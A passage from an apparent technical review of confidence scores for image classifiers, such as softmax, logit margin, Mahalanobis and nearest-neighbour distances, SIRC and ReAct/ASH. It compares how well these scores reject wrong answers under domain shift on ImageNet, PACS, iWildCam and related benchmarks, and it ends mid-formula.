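Heng and Soh treat abstention as a statistical test. Correctly classified images follow one distribution, with density p_c(x), and misclassified images follow another, with density p_w(x). Both distributions include clean and shifted images. The system estimates which distribution each new image came from.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that the best rule for such a guess is to accept an image when p_c(x)/p_w(x) is above a threshold. Of all the rules that reject the same share of right answers, this one accepts the fewest wrong answers.

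A hypothetical mix of 1,000 images, 800 of them classified correctly, shows why. The ratio in the last column is a group's share of all correct answers divided by its share of all wrong answers.

| Group | Right | Wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 500 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Clean sketches | 200 | 30 | 1.67 |
| Cluttered photographs | 60 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Smudged sketches | 40 | 100 | 0.10 |

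Suppose the system has to keep 700 right answers. If it accepts groups in order of their ratio, it takes the clear photographs and the clean sketches, and lets through 40 wrong answers. If it instead ranks images only by how much they look like training photographs, it takes both groups of photographs first. It then needs 70% of the clean sketches to reach 700 right answers, and lets through 91 wrong ones.

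Bayes' rule connects the ratio to something more familiar:

P(right | x) / P(wrong | x) = [p_c(x) / p_w(x)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)]

The last factor is the same for every image, so ranking images by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the probability that their labels are right. The formula has no term for whether an image is ordinary or shifted, so a new domain affects the ranking only by changing that probability.

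### Which scores come close

Ranking images by their largest softmax probability gives the best order if that probability equals the chance that the predicted label is right. The order can still be right when the probabilities are inaccurate, for example if a score of 0.9 always means a 70% chance and 0.8 always means 60%. The order suffers when the same score means different things for different images. If the labels are right for 80% of photographs that score 0.8 and 60% of sketches that score 0.9, softmax ranks the sketches above the photographs. A higher score therefore has to mean a higher chance of being right across the whole mix, not only within each domain.

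Better calibration doesn't guarantee that a classifier will accept right answers before wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports that adjusting the temperature brought confidence much closer to accuracy but did not bring the order of acceptance closer to the ideal one. The gap between the actual and ideal orders also grew as shifts became more severe.

The logit margin needs one more condition. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two largest class probabilities and L the total probability of all the other classes. Then

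p₁/p₂ = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] × (1 + L/p₂)

The margin is the logarithm of the left side, and p₁/(1 − p₁) is the odds of a right answer if the classifier is calibrated. When L is much smaller than p₂, the last factor is close to 1 and the margin ranks images almost exactly by those odds. For example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, the margin is 0.43 and the logarithm of the odds is 0.41. But if ten classes share the remaining 0.4 equally, the margin rises to 2.71 while the chance of a right answer stays 0.6.

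With a perfectly calibrated classifier, the margin could never beat softmax. If it does in an experiment, the softmax probabilities must be miscalibrated, and an unsuitable temperature is a likely cause. Heng and Soh tested softmax only at a temperature of 1. A lower temperature would have brought its ranking closer to the margin's, so tuning could probably have removed much of the margin's advantage.

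Distance from the training data estimates how common similar images were in training, not the ratio. It can be small for an ambiguous photograph and large for a clear sketch that the model labels correctly. Distance alone catches wrong answers well only if mistakes become more common as images get further from the training data. This seems to be roughly what happened at the new camera sites in TerraIncognita.

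### Measuring the distance to past mistakes

Heng and Soh changed the two standard distance scores so that they estimate the ratio:

1. Run the classifier on labelled training images, and separate the features of the images it labels correctly from those it mislabels.
2. Measure the new image's distance to each of the two sets.
3. Give the image a higher score the closer it is to the right answers compared with the wrong ones.

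For nearest neighbours, the score is log(v/u), where u is the distance to the k-th nearest image the classifier labelled correctly and v is the distance to the k-th nearest image it mislabelled. Suppose one image has u = 0.5 and v = 0.4, and another has u = 0.8 and v = 1.6. The ordinary score ranks the first image higher because it is closer to the training data. The new score ranks the second higher (0.69 against −0.22) because the first is closer to mislabelled images than to correctly labelled ones. Heng and Soh average the logarithms over the 25 nearest images in each set, which gave slightly better results.

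The Mahalanobis version fits class averages and a covariance matrix to the images the classifier got right, fits another set to those it got wrong, and compares the two distances. Heng and Soh prove that this ranks the images optimally if the features in both groups are Gaussian. The neighbour version doesn't assume Gaussian features, but its proof holds only in the limit as the number of images in both groups grows to infinity.

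Unlike an ordinary nearest-neighbour score, the new versions need labels to identify mistakes. They don't need shifted images, so they rely on mistakes in a new domain resembling those on clean images.

Heng and Soh also add the margin to each distance score:

combined score = distance score + λ × margin

The constant λ keeps either part from overwhelming the other. On one network, Heng and Soh multiplied the margin by 1,000 before adding it to the Mahalanobis version and by 0.5 for the neighbour version, so λ has to be set again for each network and score. The two scores are added because, if each were the logarithm of a ratio and they gave independent evidence, their sum would be the logarithm of the combined ratio. Heng and Soh's proof assumes that the densities factor in a similar way. This can't be exactly true in general, since the network computes the logits from the features.

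With a version of CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the neighbour version plus the margin had an AURC of 3.98% using all the labelled training images, 4.58% using 1% of them and 4.81% using 0.1%, compared with 4.83% for the margin alone. The AURC of the Mahalanobis version plus the margin rose from 4.13% with all the labels to 10.5% with 1% of them, because this version has to estimate an average for every class.

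On a small dataset, the classifier would make too few mistakes for this method. If it gets 99% of 8,000 training images right, it makes only 80 mistakes, and estimating a covariance matrix for 2,048 features takes far more. Heng and Soh's image tests all used ImageNet, which is far larger, so they don't show whether the method would work on PACS.

### Results on mixed ImageNet sets

Heng and Soh's main supervised network was EVA, a large vision transformer. They tested it on ImageNet's validation images alone, then on those images mixed with ImageNet-V2, with ImageNet-Sketch, and with the most severely corrupted images in ImageNet-C. The table gives AURC as a percentage. AURC here means the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all coverage levels.

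| Score | Photographs only | With V2 | With sketches | With damaged images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.32 | 3.85 | 8.15 | 6.41 | 5.43 |
| Max-logit | 4.53 | 5.16 | 10.3 | 7.98 | 6.99 |
| Energy | 6.82 | 7.58 | 14.0 | 11.1 | 9.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.00 | 4.31 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 5.56 |
| Mahalanobis | 4.01 | 4.32 | 7.26 | 6.80 | 5.60 |
| Margin | 2.33 | 2.72 | 5.90 | 5.50 | 4.11 |
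| Neighbours, right against wrong | 2.60 | 2.99 | 5.91 | 5.74 | 4.31 |
| Mahalanobis, right against wrong | 2.56 | 2.90 | 5.76 | 5.50 | 4.18 |
| Mahalanobis, right against wrong, plus margin | 2.26 | 2.61 | 5.45 | 5.12 | 3.86 |

Replacing softmax with the margin lowers the average by 1.32 points and takes one subtraction per image. Adding the Mahalanobis comparison lowers it by another 0.25 points but requires stored statistics and labelled training images.

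The plain distance scores beat softmax only in the mix with sketches. Unusual appearance helps predict errors there because EVA mislabels about 30% of the sketches and 11% of the photographs (both rates follow from the published AURC and normalised AURC). But AURC doesn't show how the answered images divide between photographs and sketches. A score can do well on this mix by ranking photographs ahead of sketches, which would be little use to someone who mainly needs the sketches labelled.

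The second network was a version of CLIP that labels an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. On the same four test sets, softmax averaged 11.5%, the margin 7.39% and the neighbour version plus the margin 6.43%.

The published CLIP table lists the wrong averages for max-logit. It repeats the Mahalanobis averages, which are 13.9% on these four sets and 11.3% on all seven sets that Heng and Soh used for CLIP. The max-logit results actually average 12.1% and 9.43%, which makes max-logit slightly better than nearest neighbours (13.1% and 9.83%) rather than worse.

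Heng and Soh also compare EVA's 3.86% with 5.01% for CLIP, but the CLIP figure averages all seven sets and the EVA figure only four. The three extra sets cover only some of the ImageNet classes, and CLIP mostly does better on them than on the other four. On the four shared sets, EVA leads by 2.57 points (3.86% against 6.43%), more than twice the lead in the paper. The paper also gives ImageNet accuracies of 84.33% for EVA and 80.39% for CLIP, while its AURC results imply about 89% and 84%.

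With a ResNet-50, softmax and the margin performed almost equally, averaging 16.5% and 16.2%, while the best combination averaged 15.8%. In the mix with sketches, softmax was the best of all the scores at 23.4%, and the combination had 24.1%. Plain nearest neighbours (36.4%) and Mahalanobis (39.9%) did badly, and Mahalanobis was worse than a random order on the sketch mix.

### Where the margin's lead comes from

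Liang, Peng and Sun's own results suggest that much of the margin's lead on EVA has little to do with shifted images. On clean ImageNet photographs, the margin had an AURC of 2.39% and softmax 3.38%. The difference was much larger among the highest-ranked photographs, with an average error rate over coverages up to 10% of 0.16% for the margin and 3.20% for softmax. EVA mislabels about 11% of all the photographs, so a high softmax score still indicated a lower risk of error. But the very highest softmax scores were not the most reliable, as the average error rate for softmax fell to 2.36% over coverages up to 50%.

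The next test added 950,000 damaged images and 17,256 images of unknown classes, so damaged images made up about 93% of the total. The margin had an AURC of 5.43%, softmax 6.56%, nearest neighbours 7.16%, max-logit 8.33% and energy 11.8%.

Softmax had a more serious problem when only the unknown classes were added. As the threshold rose and coverage approached zero, the error rate climbed almost back to its level when the system answered every image. An operator who kept raising the threshold would therefore have made the system less reliable. Max-logit, energy and ViM had the same problem, but the margin and nearest neighbours did not.

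The margin had no such lead on iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap images. Liang, Peng and Sun tested a network that led the dataset's public ranking, with 8,154 images from familiar sites and 42,791 from new ones.

| Score | Familiar sites | Familiar and new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Margin | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 15.3 | 10.7 |
| ViM | 15.7 | 12.2 |
| Max-logit | 24.7 | 27.9 |
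| Energy | 29.9 | 34.4 |

Max-logit and energy did very badly even at familiar sites, so on this network the overall level of the logits is a poor guide to whether a label is right. Nearest neighbours almost caught up with softmax once the new sites were included. The comparison probably understates how well distance-based scores can work, because Liang, Peng and Sun measured distances between logits instead of features. They also fitted both nearest neighbours and ViM on only about five images for every class on the list.

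Their example with four clusters of points suggests when the margin should help. Small random shifts pushed some points just over a class boundary, where their margins were small, and the margin ranked them well. Larger shifts moved points deep into the wrong cluster, so many wrong answers had large margins and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage.

### Softmax against the newer detectors

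Averly and Chao compared softmax with max-logit, energy, ViM and GradNorm on a range of ImageNet classifiers, but did not test the margin or nearest neighbours. Softmax was the best at rejecting ordinary photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, whichever classifier they used. It was also generally the best at separating right from wrong labels on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. No method was consistently best on unknown classes, where softmax fell behind on the most accurate classifiers but did best with a CLIP ResNet-50. Softmax was also better at catching wrong answers in the ImageNet-OOD experiments, which did not test the margin either.

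Softmax was the best of the five scores but was still unsafe to use on sketches. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 24.1% of the sketches correctly, but softmax accepted 65.7% of all the sketches at the 95% threshold. Even if it had accepted every correctly labelled sketch, almost two thirds of the accepted sketches would have had wrong labels.

Averly and Chao recommend a threshold that accepts 95% of the ordinary images that the classifier labels *correctly*. Correctly labelled images tend to have higher scores, so this threshold is stricter than the usual one. It rejects more ordinary images, but the classifier mislabels most of the extra ones. With a ResNet-50, every score accepted a smaller share of unknown-class images at the new threshold. Softmax improved the most and matched the newer scores. The method needs labelled validation images, which most developers already have. It suits the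 goal of catching wrong answers better because it fixes the share of right answers lost on ordinary images.

They also found that mistakes on shifted images were easier to separate when the classifier was more accurate on those images. Part of this trend comes from how they measured separation. They used F1, which combines the accuracy of the accepted images with the share of right answers kept. A system that accepts every image, and so detects no mistakes, has an F1 of 0.39 if 24.1% of its labels are right and 0.93 if 87.7% are.

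One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that included heavier image alteration and softened labels. It was more accurate than many of the other classifiers, but its mistakes were harder to detect. Averly and Chao suspect that some of these training techniques make overconfidence worse. A similar effect might explain why softmax ranks EVA's most confident answers so badly.

### When a second score helps

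Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed a combination called SIRC to reject both mislabelled ordinary images and unknown classes. Its main part is softmax (or the entropy of the softmax probabilities), and its second part, S, describes the features. S can be the total size of the features or the negative of the residual that ViM uses. With softmax as the main part,

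SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−(S − a)/s))

where s is the standard deviation of S on ordinary images and a lies three standard deviations below its average. The first bracket is the softmax doubt, and the second multiplies it. The multiplier is 1.05 when S is average, 2 when S is three standard deviations below average, and 8.4 when it is five below. An image with a softmax score of 0.95 and very unusual features then ranks about level with an ordinary-looking image that scores 0.60.

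A plain weighted sum lets the second score change the ranking of all images, including ordinary ones, where it may be useless. For a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, softmax separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 90.4%. Energy reached 82.1%, ViM 80.6% and the residual alone 47.6%, which is no better than chance. SIRC scored less than 0.2 points below softmax. Across nine sets of unknown images, the average AUROC for separating them from correctly classified images rose from 91.0% to 92.6% when SIRC combined softmax with the residual.

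SIRC also limits the damage when its second score fails. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual did worse than chance. ViM, which adds the residual to energy, accepted 44.6% of these frames at a threshold that kept 95% of right answers, compared with 14.2% for energy alone. Using SIRC to add the residual to entropy raised the share accepted only from 17.6% to 18.1%.

Xia and Bouganis found that softmax alone was best when most of the errors were misclassified ordinary images, but SIRC improved relative to it as images from unknown classes became more common.

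SIRC was not designed for known classes in new domains, and the evidence on how well it works there is mixed. On EVA, with damaged images and unknown classes included, Liang, Peng and Sun found almost no difference between SIRC (6.52%) and softmax (6.56%). Heng and Soh found SIRC worse on all three networks. With their ResNet-50, its AURC was 18.9% on ordinary photographs alone, against 9.67% for softmax. That gap is hard to reconcile with SIRC's formula, which should hardly reorder ordinary images because it multiplies the doubt by only 1.37 even when S is two standard deviations below average. A difference in how the two teams set up SIRC seems a likelier explanation than a flaw in the method.

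In Heng and Soh's other combinations, pairing a feature-space distance with a logit score helped much more than pairing two scores of the same kind. On CLIP and the four shared test sets, the neighbour version had an AURC of 7.32%, and adding the Mahalanobis version made it slightly worse, at 7.46%. Adding softmax to the margin changed the AURC from 7.39% to 7.35%, while pairing the neighbour version with the margin lowered it to 6.43%. Two distances in the same feature space tend to make the same mistakes, as do two scores from the same logits. In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues similarly criticise methods that combine scores from the same full feature vector, since a defect in the features can weaken both scores at once.

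Even combining a distance score with a logit score doesn't always help. On EVA with unknown classes, the Mahalanobis version had an AURC of 5.70% alone and 5.75% with the margin added. The margin alone was worse, at 6.80%, and apparently added nothing new. On CLIP with unknown classes, however, adding the margin to the neighbour version lowered AURC from 9.09% to 8.31%.

Fitting the weights to data does not guarantee an improvement either. Gogulapati found that AUROC fell after adding a feature distance to softmax and entropy. The fit maximised the likelihood of the right and wrong labels rather than the quality of the ranking, which is what AUROC measures. It was also based on only 76 mistakes. With 250 further labelled images to set a threshold, no threshold on the list could guarantee an error rate below 5% for the three-part score.

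A combination of scores should therefore outperform the best single score in it on labelled images before anyone uses it. Ordinary validation images can show that adding a second score does harm, but they can't show whether it helps on sketches or at a new camera site. Checking that requires some labelled images from the new domain, kept separate from the ones used for the final test.

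## Whether the ranking holds for other networks and training data

In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues compared 16 existing scores on five networks. In their results, the ranking of softmax and energy depends on the network. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, energy detects unseen classes better than softmax, with an average AUROC of 82.0% against 78.8%. On two transformers with the same 1,000 classes, softmax is slightly ahead (79.9% against 79.3%, and 85.0% against 84.0%).

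Müller and colleagues found no significant effect of the classifier, but their results were noisy. Architecture, pretraining and the variety of the training images could each change the ranking of the scores, and published comparisons often vary two of these at once.

### A convolutional network and a fine-tuned transformer

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The training datasets for both networks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

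They used CLIP to grade the unfamiliar test sets as near, mid or far. Two distances compared a whole test set with the whole training set. Two others measured how far the test images lay from the closest training class, one using the average image of the class and the other its written name. A clustering algorithm then sorted the test sets into the three groups. When CIFAR-10 was the training set, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet were near, house numbers and two sets of scenes were mid, and textures and the Places photographs were far.

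The grades are rough. House-number images are the furthest from CIFAR-10 by one measure of distance between whole datasets, but they are closer than TinyImageNet to CIFAR-10's class averages. All these datasets also count as unseen classes, so the grades don't show how sketches of known classes would score.

The table lists the scores that most often led.

| Task | VGG-13, from scratch | Fine-tuned transformer |
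|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on ordinary images | softmax, GEN | softmax, GEN, two other entropy scores |
| Near | energy, max-logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA, ViM |
| Mid | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Far | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA, ViM |

GEN is a form of entropy computed from the softmax probabilities. NNGuide multiplies energy by the image's similarity to stored training images. fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes, and CTM measures the angle between the features and the class weights. Kernel PCA extends PCA reconstruction so that it can follow curved shapes.

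Softmax and related scores are best at catching ordinary mistakes on both networks, which agrees with most earlier evidence. Under stronger shifts, no score leads on both networks.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute this to how the features are arranged. In the VGG-13, the average features of each class point in almost the same direction as the last layer's weights for that class. Their published measurements imply an alignment of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.37 to 0.57 for the transformer. The angle between an image's features and the class weights is a good measure of familiarity only if the weights point toward the features of the training images.

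This explanation is plausible, but the architecture may not be responsible, because only the transformer was pretrained. Its pretraining data also included ImageNet, the source of TinyImageNet, which serves as an unfamiliar set in three of the four tasks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that they did not fully check for such overlap.

### How the rank test works

They chose the leading scores with a rank-based test. Raw AUGRC values are many times larger on some test sets than on others, so the hardest sets would dominate an average. Their worked example compares how well six scores detect ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10, using 15 trained networks (three training methods, five runs each).

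1. For each network, rank the scores from 1 (best) to 6.
2. Average each score's ranks. GEN gets 1.7, a confidence output learned during training 2.2, softmax 3.1, CTM 3.9, fDBD 4.6 and energy 5.5. Equally good scores would all average about 3.5.
3. Use the Friedman test to ask how often chance alone would spread the averages this far apart. Here the answer is about once in 120 million.
4. Compare the scores in pairs. Six scores make 15 pairs, so a 5% test would give 0.75 false alarms on average even if all the scores were equal. Holm's correction prevents this by requiring a p-value below 0.05/15 for the strongest pair, below 0.05/14 for the next, and so on until a pair fails.
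5. Group scores that show no significant difference from one another. GEN and the learned confidence form the top group.

A significant difference in rank can be tiny in practice. In one of the 15 networks, AUGRC (apparently multiplied by 1,000) was 4.62 for GEN and 4.74 for softmax. Softmax therefore accepted about one more mistake per 10,000 images than GEN, averaged over all coverages.

Which methods are grouped together also depends on the pairwise test. The published groups separate GEN from softmax, but with the paper's reported standard error of 0.68 ranks, the gap of 1.4 ranks between them would not be significant after Holm's correction.

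All 15 networks were trained on CIFAR-10, so the p-value of one in 120 million shows only that the order would probably hold if someone retrained such networks on CIFAR-10. It is not evidence that the order would hold for a new dataset or architecture. To show that a ranking holds for new domains, the test has to rank the scores once per domain.

### What changes between convolutional networks and transformers

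*CORE* gives a more direct comparison because three of its networks share ImageNet's classes. The table shows AUROC averaged over eight sets of unseen classes.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Max-logit | 82.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| ReAct | 86.2 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| ASH | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| GradNorm | 81.7 | 51.8 | 39.3 |
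| ViM | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.6 | 77.2 | 87.9 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of images stored | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, all images stored | 79.5 | 77.8 | 85.9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that feature-space scores are especially sensitive to architecture. One of their main examples is the nearest-neighbour method, which falls from 81.5% on a ResNet-18 to 44.8% on the ViT. But the ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-100 with all the training images stored, while the ViT classified ImageNet with only 1% stored. When all the ImageNet training images are stored, the method reaches 77.8% on the ViT, 1.7 points below its result on the ResNet-50.

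Most of the collapse therefore comes from the small store of images. This effect is hard to explain fully, because storing 10% of the images gave the ViT only 37.0%, worse than storing 1%. Hubness or a poor choice of k may contribute, but neither obviously explains the dip.

Plain Mahalanobis performs much better on both transformers than on the ResNet-50. ASH and GradNorm depend most on the network, with scores that vary by more than 40 points. ASH removes activations, which suits convolutional networks because their features are often close to zero anyway, but destroys information in transformers, whose features are spread more evenly.

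GradNorm was among the best scores on Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's transformer, but here it is at or below chance on both the ViT and the Swin. Their best versions first projected the features onto the main directions of the predicted class, and their tasks had at most 200 classes. Either difference could matter, so using GradNorm on all transformers would be a poor rule. The ViT and Swin also differ by 12 points with ViM, so results from one transformer don't necessarily hold for others.

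The test images can also favour some networks over others. ImageNet-O, one of the eight sets, contains only images that a ResNet-50 had confidently given a known label. On the ResNet-50, normalised Mahalanobis beats max-logit by 0.3 points over all eight sets but loses by 2.5 points (80.7% against 83.2%) when ImageNet-O is left out. On both transformers, it stays ahead without ImageNet-O.

### Classifiers trained on a single domain

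Many practical classifiers learn from only one kind of image, such as stained tissue slides or satellite pictures. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) that this makes new domains harder to detect.

When a network is trained only on tissue slides, recording that an image is a tissue slide doesn't help it tell one tissue from another. Training therefore tends to discard that information and keep only the directions in feature space that separate the classes. If the features of a street photograph also vary mainly in those few directions, neither distances nor logits can show how different the photograph is from the slides. This has been called domain-sensitivity collapse.

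They measured it by the *effective rank*, roughly the number of directions that share the variation in the features. A ResNet-50 trained on six classes of colon tissue had an effective rank of 5.2, out of a possible 2,048. In six of their eight datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The exceptions were photographs of waste and rocks, which had effective ranks of 79 and 308 and whose classes are visually more varied.

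For each dataset, they held out about a third of the classes and tested the classifier on two kinds of unfamiliar image, those from the held-out classes and those from unrelated sources such as handwritten digits, textures and chest X-rays. The table gives the share of ordinary images that each score wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over the eight datasets.

| Network and score | Other domains | New classes, same domain |
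|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 51.3% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50, energy | 52.7% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50, ViM | 26.4% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| DINOv2 without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2 after fine-tuning, Mahalanobis | 22.3% | 68.3% |

DINOv2 is a network pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images. The results in the last two rows are the best evidence for the mechanism because they start from the same network. Fine-tuning on one domain made it much worse at detecting images from other domains and somewhat better at detecting images of new classes.

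Yang, Kar and colleagues also trained the ResNet-50 to predict the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the classes. This lowered the rate on other domains from 25.6% to 13.9% for Mahalanobis and from 35.0% to 22.7% for nearest neighbours. The result fits their explanation, although DINOv2 may have improved the features in other ways.

The study has no matching classifier trained on several domains, and fine-tuning on varied images might have done as much damage. The degree of collapse is also a poor predictor of which datasets are difficult. On the ResNet-50, Mahalanobis's rate was 6.3% for fashion pictures and 52.2% for food, though both had collapsed to about one direction per class. With fine-tuned DINOv2, rocks was the hardest dataset, at 59.8%, though it had collapsed least on the ResNet-50. Food and rocks may be hard simply because they are ordinary photographs, like many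 of the unfamiliar images.

### What this means for leave-one-domain-out tests

In leave-one-domain-out tests on PACS, a classifier tested on sketches has been trained on photographs, art and cartoons. If that variety helps the network retain information about style, these tests will overstate how well the scores would detect new domains for a classifier trained on images from a single hospital scanner. The PACS results may therefore not apply to single-source classifiers.

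The bias could also be in the opposite direction. According to Yang, Kar and colleagues, ImageNet classifiers avoid the collapse because appearance helps to separate their classes. In PACS, every class appears in every style, so style is little help in predicting the class, and training may still discard it. Training on elephants in three styles may even make the network ignore style more.

Camera traps may be an exception. The background can help to identify the animal there, so training has a reason to preserve it.

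A fairly small experiment could test this directly by training one network on photographs alone and another on the same number of images divided among photographs, art and cartoons, then comparing the scores on sketches. The results should include both networks' accuracy on the sketches, because the one trained only on photographs will probably make more mistakes, which changes what a wrong-answer detector has to catch.

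### Features from CLIP and DINOv2

With large pretrained networks, a system can classify images without any training of its own. For CLIP, the score can be the image's highest similarity to any class name. DINOv2 has no text encoder, but a system can compare the image's features with those of stored training images or with class averages.

In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024) compared pretrained networks on DomainNet, with 50 known and 50 unknown classes. The labelled images came from five domains and the test images from the sixth, so a good score had to accept the known classes in a new style. Nearest neighbours in the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 had an AUROC of 61.7%. Distance to class averages in DINOv2's features reached 72.2%, and CLIP with class names reached 81.7%.

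The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of network. CLIP's class-name score doesn't use the training images, so their style can't affect it. When the researchers used CLIP's image features instead, the results were worse than DINOv2's. When the domain didn't change, CLIP's image features did better than its class names, which were little help with textures, aerial pictures and car models.

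Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of nearest neighbours on DINOv2 from 71.3% to 74.8%, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, it also raised the share of unknown images accepted, from 80.8% to 83.2%. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks gave an AUROC of 78.6%, better than either network alone. The same averaging made smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet perform worse.

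CLIP saw sketches and paintings during pretraining, so a "held-out" domain is missing only from the labelled images. The same may be true of DINOv2, though no one appears to have measured how much of each DomainNet style was in either network's pretraining data.

Images in a style the network saw during pretraining can still be far from the stored training images. Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 almost perfectly separated tissue slides, food and the other datasets from other domains, many of which were ordinary photographs like those in its pretraining data. Testing a domain that is absent from both the pretraining data and the stored images requires images that can't have been used in pretraining, such as pictures from a camera installed after the network was trained.

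One network can label an image while another computes its score. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, took labels from six ImageNet classifiers and measured distances in the features of separate networks. They summarised how much accuracy rises as coverage falls with a number between 0 (no gain) and 1, though even a perfect ranking would reach only about 0.81 for a classifier with 70% accuracy.

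On the ImageNet-V2 images used for tuning, the larger of the two DINOv2 networks scored between 0.42 and 0.49 for all six classifiers, which included both convolutional networks and transformers. When a ResNet-50 supplied the labels, changing the feature network from MobileNet to DINOv2 raised the result from 0.21 to 0.49. So a shared feature network can make a score less dependent on the classifier, but this requires running a second network on every image.

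### How many networks, seeds and domains

There is no standard rule, but the following seems a reasonable minimum for claiming that one score is better than another on new domains.

1. **Use four networks.** Take one convolutional network and one transformer, each pretrained once with labels and once without. Architecture and pretraining then vary separately. A second kind of transformer would be the most useful addition.
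2. **Train each network three times** with different random seeds, and average the results. More seeds make each result steadier but don't replace more domains.
3. **Hold out at least 12 domains**, for example all those in PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. This takes 144 training runs, half as many as Müller and colleagues needed.
4. **Count wins by domain.** For each domain, average the difference between the two scores over all the networks. If the scores were equally good, one of them would win in at least 10 of the 12 domains only about 4% of the time. With PACS alone, a clean sweep of four domains would happen by chance one time in eight.
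5. **Choose the comparison beforehand.** With all 15 pairs of six scores and Holm's correction, even 11 wins out of 12 would not be enough for the strongest pair.
6. **Check each network and dataset separately.** Domains in one dataset share most of their training images, so the 12 results are not fully independent. If the lead reverses on one network, the ranking depends on the network.

A lead that passes these checks is probably real if it averages at least 2 points, in AUROC or in selective accuracy at equal coverage. This threshold is a judgement, and a higher one may be justified where mistakes are serious. For results from a single network, 5 points is a safer minimum. In *CORE*, energy led softmax by 3.2 points on the ResNet-50 and ReAct led normalised Mahalanobis by 3.7, but both leads reversed on the two transformers.

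A team that will only ever use one network can skip the other three and spend the effort on labelled images from more sites.

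## What better detection costs in accuracy on ordinary images

Adding a detector to a classifier can reduce the number of correct answers on ordinary images in three ways. The threshold rejects some images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Some methods alter the features to improve the score, which can also change the predicted label. Others retrain the classifier, which may make it less accurate. The accuracy column in a results table usually leaves out the loss from the threshold, because it includes the classifier's labels for images the detector would reject.

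### Right answers lost to the threshold

The harm from the 95% threshold depends on how many of the rejected images the classifier would have labelled correctly. In this invented example, a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 ordinary images correctly, and each row shows a different score that rejects 50 of the 1,000.

| Rejected images | Right answers kept | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 right, 40 wrong | 890 | 93.7% |
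| 40 right, 10 wrong | 860 | 90.5% |
| 45 right, 5 wrong (as at random) | 855 | 90.0% |
| 50 right, 0 wrong | 850 | 89.5% |

In the second row, the classifier had labelled four out of five rejected images correctly, yet selective accuracy rises by half a point. It rises whenever accuracy on the rejected images is lower than accuracy on the whole set. Rejecting images can't increase the number of correct answers, because a detector doesn't correct labels. If a paper reported only selective accuracy, this score would look like a small improvement, and readers wouldn't see that 40 correct answers had been lost.

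The loss is harder to avoid with a very accurate classifier. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary images makes only 10 mistakes per 1,000, so if 50 of those 1,000 are rejected, at least 40 of them had been classified correctly. The SVIRO classifiers must be close to this accuracy on familiar car interiors.

Scores also differ in which ordinary images they reject. In Xia and Bouganis's experiment, ViM's residual separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, so its rejections would look like the third row. Max-logit tends to keep ordinary images that the classifier mislabels, so at the same coverage it rejects more correctly labelled ones.

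The loss may be much larger than 5% if the threshold isn't set to keep a fixed share of ordinary images. For example, it may be set to restore ordinary accuracy or to catch a given share of unfamiliar images.

### Altering the features

ReAct clips large feature values, and a system that takes its labels from the clipped features can lose accuracy. Sun and colleagues measured this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 that was 75.08% accurate without clipping. Its accuracy was 75.12% with clipping at the 99th percentile, 74.76% at the 95th, 73.75% at the 90th and 67.14% at the 65th.

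The 90th percentile gave the best detection, but the 95th seems a better choice if the same features must be used for both detection and classification. At the 95th percentile, the system accepted 35.4% of unfamiliar images, compared with 31.4% at the 90th, but it lost only 0.3 points of accuracy instead of 1.3.

Activation shaping, or ASH, removes the small feature values instead. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe three versions. All of them set a fixed percentage of an image's features, starting with the smallest, to zero. ASH-P leaves the remaining features alone, ASH-B gives them all the same value, and ASH-S multiplies them by

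exp(sum of all features / sum of the remaining features)

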